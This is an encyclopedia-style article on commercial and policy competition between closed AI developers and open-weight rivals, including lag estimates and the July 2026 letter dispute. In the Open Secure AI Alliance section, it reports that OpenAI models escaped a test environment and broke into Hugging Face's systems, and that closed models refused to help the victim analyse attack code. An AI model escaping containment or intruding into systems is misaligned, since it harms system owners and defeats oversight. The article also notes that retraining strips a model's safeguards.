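# Competition between frontier AI developers and their commercial tactics against open-source rivals

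## Closed and open-weight AI models and how their makers earn money

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed developers, which keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access. Other developers, most of the leading ones Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two groups compete for many of the same customers, and closed developers also compete hard with one another. They use contract terms, prices, control over who may use a model, takeovers and lobbying. Closed developers defend many of these tactics as safety measures or as protection for costly work, while critics say large firms are using them to shut out cheaper rivals.

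### Weights, and what "open" promises

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text through the network and adjusts the values until the network reproduces the patterns in the text. The final values, called weights, contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model without the training data. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* explains that running a model costs many orders of magnitude less than training it. Weights are an awkward commercial asset because they can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to copy.

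The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The maker can refuse requests, swap in a different version or close an account. The maker of an open-weight model gives up those powers on release. Users can run the model on their own machines, keep their data there and train the model further. For example, the search company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and removed or reduced the political censorship that DeepSeek had trained into it. But the largest open-weight models are too big for most users to run on their own hardware, so many people who use an open-weight model still rent it from a company with a data centre.

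"Open source" means more than "open-weight". In software, it refers to the freedom to use, study, modify and share a program. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, extends these freedoms to AI. It requires developers who call their weights open source to also release the code and information about the data used to produce them. Most developers of "open" models publish the architecture and weights but not the training process, so "open-weight" is more accurate. Open-source tools, by contrast, are ordinary software with public, reusable code. Many of the tools in dispute are harnesses, programs that give a model tools and run it through a task. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its Claude models, while OpenCode is an open-source harness that can call models from many developers.

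Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use. Under Meta's Llama 2 licence of 2023, a company with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for separate terms. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) describes developers releasing permissive and restricted models from the same family on the same day, and notes that some of Mistral's models have terms that prohibit supplying them commercially. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) classes 51% of the 96 models the firm tracks as open in some way. It adds that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, licences that rely on copyright would lose their legal basis.

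### How closed developers sell access

AI developers usually charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. Business customers pay for the tokens their software sends to the model and the tokens the model returns. Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of this business, because the company had to publish them before selling shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for the same months of 2025, and the company expects payment by use to remain the "substantial majority" of its income. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

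Subscriptions are the other direct source of revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists Pro and Max as the paid tiers. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so the maker's margin depends on how much they, or the software they connect, use the model within the plan's limits.

The third route is through cloud companies. Customers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts; the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. This channel produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It is expensive, with fees to such partners rising by $2.7 billion in a year. Anthropic also warned investors that the cloud companies can see its pricing and could favour their own models.

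OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. According to Reuters' sources, cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Anthropic depends almost entirely on selling model access. AFP reported in an article on TechCentral.ie that "substantially all" of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools and that it has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on. A cheaper substitute for Claude therefore hurts Anthropic more directly than a cheaper substitute for Gemini hurts Google.

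### What open-weight developers get in return

When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can also earn money by running it. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can all offer the same model, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants more American releases. In an MIT Sloan article, the researcher Frank Nagle compares the hosts to Red Hat, which built a business on support and training for the free Linux operating system. Customers pay the host to take on the risk of breakdowns and security failures.

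The original developer can also host its own model. DeepSeek launched an app and a paid API for R1 on the same day it released the weights. A developer can also release a model under a restricted licence and sell the reserved rights through enterprise contracts. But much of the money behind open-weight models comes from other sources. Alibaba's models bring customers to its cloud, Nvidia's help it sell chips, and IBM's bring clients to its consulting business. Meta can draw on its advertising profits, while Moonshot relies on venture capital. The Chinese state also supports the country's developers through means such as an $8 billion AI investment fund, which RedMonk links to Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

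*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs at the time, so long-term aims must account for the rest. The estimate comes from an economic model in which developers choose how open to be and application builders then choose what to build on. It was built with data from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models. The result depends on how well the economic model captures developers' choices, but revenue figures are consistent with it. Open models account for 20% of use by token volume and 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla data in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. If these figures are right, a token from a closed model earns about six times as much as one from an open model.

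The same split is sharper in data from model routers, which send a customer's requests to any of several makers' models. At one router, Vercel, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic took nearly two thirds of the spending. Routers make switching easy, so their customers probably lean towards cheap models more than most. OpenRouter, another popular source for such statistics, handled only about 1% of world spending on running models when MIT Sloan researchers studied it in 2025.

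### The companies in December 2026

OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) sell closed flagship models, though Google also publishes the smaller Gemma models and OpenAI has released some open weights. Meta became the leading American publisher of open weights with its Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched a closed successor, Muse Spark. It then announced an open-weight offshoot, Muse Glimmer, but had not released the weights by early September, according to RedMonk. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

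Open-weight developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family; and Z.ai, a Tsinghua University spin-off that makes GLM and went public in January 2026. Mistral, in France, is the main European contender.

Chip and cloud firms supply AI developers and also compete with them. Nvidia sells processors to both closed and open developers and publishes its own models. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. At an Amazon conference in 2025, Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said he would not give away a model that had cost him billions to build. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which immediately ranked first among American open-weight models.

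A few dates mark how the competition reached this point:

- **2023:** Meta gave researchers its first Llama model in February, and the weights leaked within about a week. In July it released Llama 2 with a licence for commercial use.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning benchmarks. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI released gpt-oss, a return to open weights after the closed GPT-3 of 2020.
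- **July 2026:** Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters the largest open-weight model up to then.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on the 19th. It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026); private placements took the total above $107 billion, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported.

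### How far open models trail

A closed developer can charge a premium as long as nobody offers the same capability for less, so its earnings depend partly on how long its lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates this lead with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each date, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates, and Epoch averages it over the whole period.

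To test whether a closed model is "not significantly better" than an open-weight one, Epoch redraws its benchmark results at random many times, recalculates the index each time and compares the two models within each redraw. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. This rule is generous, and a gap of about two points can count as level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, about two points below a Google model from the previous November, but its uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

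Epoch AI found in its earlier analysis that open models trailed on this measure by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, between January 2023 and October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average was four months and 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month average would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model to score clearly higher.

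Four months is probably also an underestimate for other reasons. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune more aggressively for the public ones, and that closed developers hold back some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and poor hosting may lower the scores, which would overstate the gap.

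The May figure is still the latest overall estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a narrower estimate, which put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest general estimate. It uses a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and a simpler rule, which counts the days since the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because the count keeps running until a better open model arrives. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka's numbers and Epoch's are not interchangeable, but by both measures the best open-weight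 models are months behind the closed ones.

Stronger claims in both directions have less support. Scott Logic declared the gap closed in mid-2026, largely because of Kimi K3, but Raschka counted K3 as 95 days behind on release. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* forecast that chip export controls and defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could stretch the Chinese lag to nine months.

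More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company earns most of its money in roughly the period before open-weight models catch up. RedMonk thinks people should watch whether open models are good enough for many customers' work, rather than how far they lag, and it judges that they have already reached the level at which coding agents became useful in late 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If they are right, some customers will stop paying for closed models' lead even while those models remain ahead.

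### The tactics and their targets

| Tactic | What the company does | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | A closed developer stops a tool, reseller or rival product from calling its models. | Open-source tools and the products of other closed developers |
| Banning training on outputs | A developer forbids customers, in its terms of service, to train competing models on its model's answers. | Chiefly open-weight developers, though the terms bind closed rivals too |
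| Pricing | A developer cuts token prices, or gives users of its own harness a better deal than users of outside software. | Open-weight and closed rivals; open-source tools where the better deal excludes them |
| Free release | A developer publishes weights, which makes it harder for others to charge for a comparable model. | Closed developers when an open-weight firm does it; open-weight developers when a closed firm does |
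| Acquisition | A developer buys the company behind a tool or service that its rivals also rely on. | Open-source tools and other closed developers |
| Lobbying | A company presses the government for rules, sanctions or legal exemptions that help it or burden its rivals. | Mostly open-weight developers, above all Chinese ones |

Critics of access cut-offs and acquisitions often call them foreclosure, a competition-law term for shutting a rival out of the inputs or customers it needs. Critics of lobbying usually allege regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve the companies those rules ought to restrain. Arguments over the danger of open weights depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow.

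## The closed developers' case for limiting access

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three largest closed developers, all want outside experts to test the most capable models before release, but none publicly asks for a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic also object to rivals building models by copying theirs. The companies had to explain their positions in July 2026, when the release of Kimi K3 led American officials to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest explanation in a post Anthropic published on 27 July.

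### The argument

The three companies have never set out a joint case, but their leaders' statements, together with the American government's complaints about copying, supply six premises:

1. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. It also cannot see who uses the model, cut off an abuser or make users install a safer version.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
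3. The most capable models already help with cyberattacks and may soon help with biological weapons. For some of these threats, attackers will gain more than defenders.
4. Authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI for military dominance and repression. A shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls maintain, holds them back.
5. Distillation gives developers in those countries much of a leading model's capability for far less computing power, so it weakens the export controls.
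6. Frontier models are expensive to build, and a developer with a lead can afford to spend time and money on safety. Copying shortens that lead and reduces the income from it.

If publication is permanent and some models are dangerous, someone should test capable models before their makers publish them. Governments should also act against copying if it undermines both the export controls and the lead.

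Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irrevocable. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies opposed to restrictions, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1 to remove its censorship, and the same kind of retraining can remove a refusal to help with an attack.

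Closed developers have more control over how their models are used, though it is far from complete. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Anthropic has disclosed that attackers used Claude Code in a state-linked espionage campaign. The company did not prevent the misuse, but it could describe afterwards what the attackers had done with its model. The maker of a downloaded model could not have done so, because it would have had no record of the attackers' activity.

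The claims about danger rest partly on forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months open models could have today's cyber capabilities and pose worse biological and nuclear threats, and that no government could then control them. He added that the large developers' closed models would bring risks too.

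Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer using its lead for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would take six extra weeks for safety work before training its next model at scale. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to 12 months, so the delay uses up roughly 12% to 23% of it. The same delay would use up a larger share of a shorter lead. But Dima also notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic therefore risks losing ground to OpenAI and Google first, and action against Chinese copying would not reduce that risk.

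### Amodei's post of 27 July

Amodei began by responding to the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He then described two "nightmare scenarios".

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. He thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone publishes the weights, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

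Amodei's secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. Open weights matter to this concern, wherever they come from. He argues that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them.

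A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would not help in either scenario. It would not affect what the Chinese army builds, and people planning attacks are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He asked for three other measures.

Amodei argues that the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and should crack down on smuggling. He reasons that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, and that China can make few advanced chips itself, so it cannot overtake the United States without American chips. Critics reply that cutting off sales mainly speeds up the growth of China's own chip industry, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. If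 they are right, the controls would delay China, but the United States would eventually lose its lead.

**Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. By this account, distillation alone cannot produce the stronger Chinese model he fears most. Distillation becomes more dangerous if Chinese developers also get enough chips to move ahead, or if American developers slow down, as Anthropic has since done.

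Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. He believes testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. In his November essay he again asked for mandatory testing, by government agencies or third parties, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*.

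Amodei has denied seeking a ban on open-weight models "as a category", but that does not rule out letting regulators block particular releases. Axios reports that he has called for an agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. Such a rule would probably restrict open models more than closed ones, even if the tests were identical, because the maker of a closed model can fix flaws found after release and a regulator can therefore be more lenient with it. Anthropic can thus truthfully say that it never sought a ban while supporting a system that might keep some of the strongest open models unpublished.

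He agreed with much of the industry letter, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected two claims that he attributed to its signatories: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he feared that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. He expected defence to take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, as an example.

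The signatories' wording is more cautious than Amodei's summary of it. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI safety and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, but not that defenders necessarily gain more. Both sides accept that open models have benefits and risks, but disagree about what to assume until there is better evidence. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release.

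### How OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI has itself published open weights, releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. A summary of its statement on the release, *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), describes gpt-oss as a way to widen access and to have other countries build on American AI. On 23 July 2026, when reporters asked about a possible ban, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Brockman made his opposition clear without quite stating it. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

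OpenAI asks for a "coherent national framework". In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a company spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but show why the United States needs to evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the most powerful tools to cyber defenders. OpenAI has not explained how the framework would work, so it is unclear whether it would prevent any open release. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, supports independent testing of frontier models before public release, as do Amodei and Hassabis, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

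OpenAI has also warned against distillation and accused DeepSeek of breaching its terms by distilling its models. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* finds this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature, since the letter defends distillation as a normal technique. But the signatories excluded "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" from that defence. OpenAI's two positions are consistent if it regards a breach of its terms as unlawful, which is open to dispute. The Decoder repeats a more serious charge, without naming a source, that OpenAI kept lobbying against open weights after it signed.

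Forlini suggests that OpenAI has a commercial reason to oppose a ban, since a government that decides which Chinese models companies may use could also tighten its control over American ones. In June the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, endorsed the letter "on behalf of Google" and said the company had "long benefited from open source", according to a Benzinga report republished by Webull. Hassabis added that "a strong and secure open ecosystem" matters if the world is to benefit from AI. He said users had downloaded Google's Gemma models more than 300 million times. According to another report on Webull, he also called for responsible standards for both open and closed systems.

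Google raised concerns about misuse before the dispute over Kimi K3. In comments to American officials, which The Decoder summarised, the company described openness as a spectrum and warned that freely available models are difficult to control. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis called Google a "huge proponent" of open science and open source, but asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing the technology.

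Hassabis made the most detailed proposal from Google's side in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published ten days before the industry letter. He wants an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry, to examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules could cover frontier models from any country, "open or closed", and would exempt everything below the frontier, presumably including Google's smaller Gemma models. Unlike Amodei, Hassabis does not ask for chip controls or action against distillation in the essay.

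### Which tactics each reason supports

Closed developers and their supporters often cite misuse, rivalry with authoritarian states, and the need to recover development costs all at once, but these reasons support different tactics.

A developer worried about misuse has grounds to keep dangerous weights private, close attackers' accounts and lobby for tests that apply to its own models too. It can also object to distillation when the copy keeps a dangerous capability but loses the safeguards. Shivam reports that Anthropic has made this complaint. But misuse is a poor reason to restrict an open model that adds little danger. It is also a poor reason to cut off an outside coding tool that competes with the developer's own, since the tool's requests still pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor and refuse them.

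Rivalry with China supports chip controls, sanctions for state-backed copying and a refusal to serve companies that an authoritarian government controls. It could also justify keeping the strongest American weights private, because the Chinese army can download open weights as easily as anyone else. That argument is weak against current American open-weight models, since the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, trails China's own Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rivalry also does not justify stopping an American company from running Chinese weights on its own servers, because running them there gives the Chinese army no new capability.

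The need to recover costs is an ordinary commercial interest that can justify keeping weights private, charging high prices and forbidding customers to train competing models on a model's outputs. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, goes further, saying his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Advocates of open models told Axios that this approach could lead to restrictions on models whose makers never copied anyone. The need to recover costs does not justify such restrictions, because a developer that built its model independently has taken nothing from its rivals. A company that wants the government to keep out a lawful, cheaper competitor needs some other reason, such as evidence that the competitor's model is dangerous.

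The safety arguments do little to justify price cuts and takeovers. Cutting prices does not make a rival's published weights safer, and buying the company behind a popular tool does not reduce what an attacker can do with a downloaded model. Companies may still have good business reasons for both tactics.

Critics doubt that Amodei's motives are as separate from Anthropic's interests as he claims. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to defend its business model. The Hindustan Times editorial argues that all three of Amodei's measures favour whoever already owns the computing power. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities.

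Self-interest is a weak guide here because, as Forlini points out, the ban's opponents also have business interests. Nvidia sells chips, and Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, benefits from cheaper models to build on. A better way to assess the charge is to look at whom Amodei's measures would restrict. Mandatory testing would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, whereas chip controls on China and action against distillation would fall almost entirely on its rivals.

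## The case for open-weight models as competitors

Axios reports that supporters of open weights see the inability to recall a published model as its main strength, because no single company can control who uses it. The argument gained force in June 2026, when government pressure took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 a day later and cited the episode as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that a customer has already downloaded. Supporters conclude that open weights give customers an alternative supplier, let researchers examine and change a model, let defenders run it on their own machines, and prevent a few firms from deciding who may use AI.

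### How the July letter came about

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. Uren (2026) notes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that independent rankings placed K3 third, second and first, depending on the test, although Moonshot said it still trailed the strongest closed models.

Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described several restrictions that American officials had considered in 2025. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so that Americans would have needed a licence to access their models. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted lighter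 regulation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left, and K3 revived the idea. An anonymous source close to the administration, who did not name any companies, also said that every three to five months leading AI developers or their allies brought it a proposal to ban open models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", and White House science office head Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. According to The Week's *AI*, about 200 smaller technology companies wrote to officials, arguing that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping the models' spread.

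The larger companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on Friday 24 July. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and Amazon and SpaceX signed later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic declined to sign, and Amodei explained why in his post of 27 July.

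### What the letter argues

The letter compares open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which became a shared base for the internet. It argues that organisations should be able to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and run cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. It also says open weights create competition among cloud providers, chipmakers and application builders as well as among model developers. Customers who train an open model on their own data can keep the result, but those who adapt a closed model depend on its maker to keep offering it.

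The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They make no commitments themselves, so OpenAI and Google could sign without publishing another model.

The letter never mentions China, although the restrictions under discussion were aimed at Chinese models. It presents open weights as a source of American strength, but the best open-weight models come from China. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that American companies use Chinese models because of their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. The committee is critical of these models, comparing them to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that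 American networks later had to remove, so its account of why customers choose them is useful support for the letter's economic argument.

Some of the committee's worries are about where a model runs. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that the safety question is who owns and operates the server. An American company that runs Chinese weights on its own machines does not have to send any data to China. But running the model elsewhere does not address the committee's other warning, that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

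The promised price competition between hosts was slow to appear with K3. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter at release, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3's licence may be part of the reason, since it requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

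Open-weight models also remain an alternative only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones. Uren reports that the Chinese government may restrict exports of new open-weight models. He also quotes Zixuan Li, a Z.ai product director, who said in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". That reason for publishing may weaken once a company has enough users. The House committee believes that Chinese developers have already begun to make money from their popularity. If publication stopped, customers would keep any weights they had downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind.

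### What researchers would lose

Researchers can usually study a closed model only by sending it requests and examining the answers. With the weights, they can also examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it, and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat their experiments. This access matters most for research that closed developers are reluctant to allow. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, says in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that some developers give special access to people studying cyber defence, but that academics studying offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

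Closed developers can also change what researchers can do with their models without telling them. According to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, AI researchers discovered that Fable 5 was covertly throttling their work. Anthropic then made the throttling visible but did not remove it. Researchers with their own copy of a model can at least be sure its developer has not altered it during an experiment.

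A ban on Chinese models would remove many of the models that people now build on. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis which found that 63% of new fine-tuned models uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. The figure covers uploads of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much academic research depends on Chinese models. Researchers could move some of their work to American models such as Gemma, gpt-oss or Amazon's Ergo, but they would have fewer models to compare and would lose the strongest open ones.

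### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, three days after the letter. The case for it drew heavily on an attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying malicious code from an attacker using it. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

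In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the alliance's members ask regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and say that the world needs both open and closed models. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco were among the founding partners, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*.

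Members of the alliance share software as well as lobby together. Nvidia contributed a framework that makes the actions of AI agents easier to trace, and Cisco released small models that help find known vulnerabilities in code. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported that the alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, with Amazon among the new members. It also announced draft guidelines for confidentially collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses, warning the people affected and publishing the lessons.

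The Hugging Face case shows why a defender might want a model that no outside company can restrict. But closed developers could avoid some of these refusals by approving trusted defenders in advance, and a model that will analyse attack code for a victim may also help an attacker.

### Concentrated control as a safety risk

The letter's signatories argue that control of AI models is also dangerous when only a few companies have it, whereas closed developers usually present that control as protection against the risks of openness. The signatories say closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If many banks, hospitals and government offices use the same model, one flaw or outage can affect them all at once. Outsiders are less likely to find the flaw beforehand because they cannot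 inspect the weights.

Another version of the argument is that closed developers can refuse to serve users. Businesses accept this risk with other suppliers because they can usually switch. If two or three companies supplied the AI that most organisations depended on, switching would be much harder, and those companies could disadvantage a competitor, a critic or a whole country by refusing service. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, argues in Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* that businesses are unwilling to rely on so few suppliers for technology central to their work.

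Concentration also makes government control easier. To take Fable 5 away from all its users, American officials had to pressure only one company. They could order American firms to stop using an open-weight model, but they could not withdraw the copies already in circulation. That protects users from a government acting unfairly, but it also prevents a government from removing a dangerous model.

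Amodei's greatest fear is of an authoritarian government having a superior model, and this supports part of the case for open-weight models. Much of the danger comes from one group having a powerful capability that nobody else can match. An American company or agency with exclusive control of such a model could abuse it too, though courts, elections and a free press would make this harder than in China.

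Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether the most powerful systems should be left to a few companies. He also doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors from obtaining comparable capabilities, since these actors could get them elsewhere.

Open weights are only a partial remedy. The best open models trail the closed ones by months, during which the leading developers have some capabilities to themselves. The largest open models also need data centres that few organisations own. And publication replaces the risk that one powerful owner will abuse a model with the risk that any of its many users will. Dependence on a few suppliers looks like the greater danger when a model mainly writes software, but a single malicious user might do more harm than an overbearing supplier if the model could help somebody make a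 pandemic-level virus. People who agree about both risks can therefore still disagree about a particular release if they differ on how dangerous the model is.

### Masnick's critique of Anthropic

In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while seeking conditions that would cripple them. He focuses on Amodei's request for action against distillation. Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests, which Masnick argues would detect a dangerous capability however the developer had produced it. Masnick concludes that a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and would only hold back cheaper competitors.

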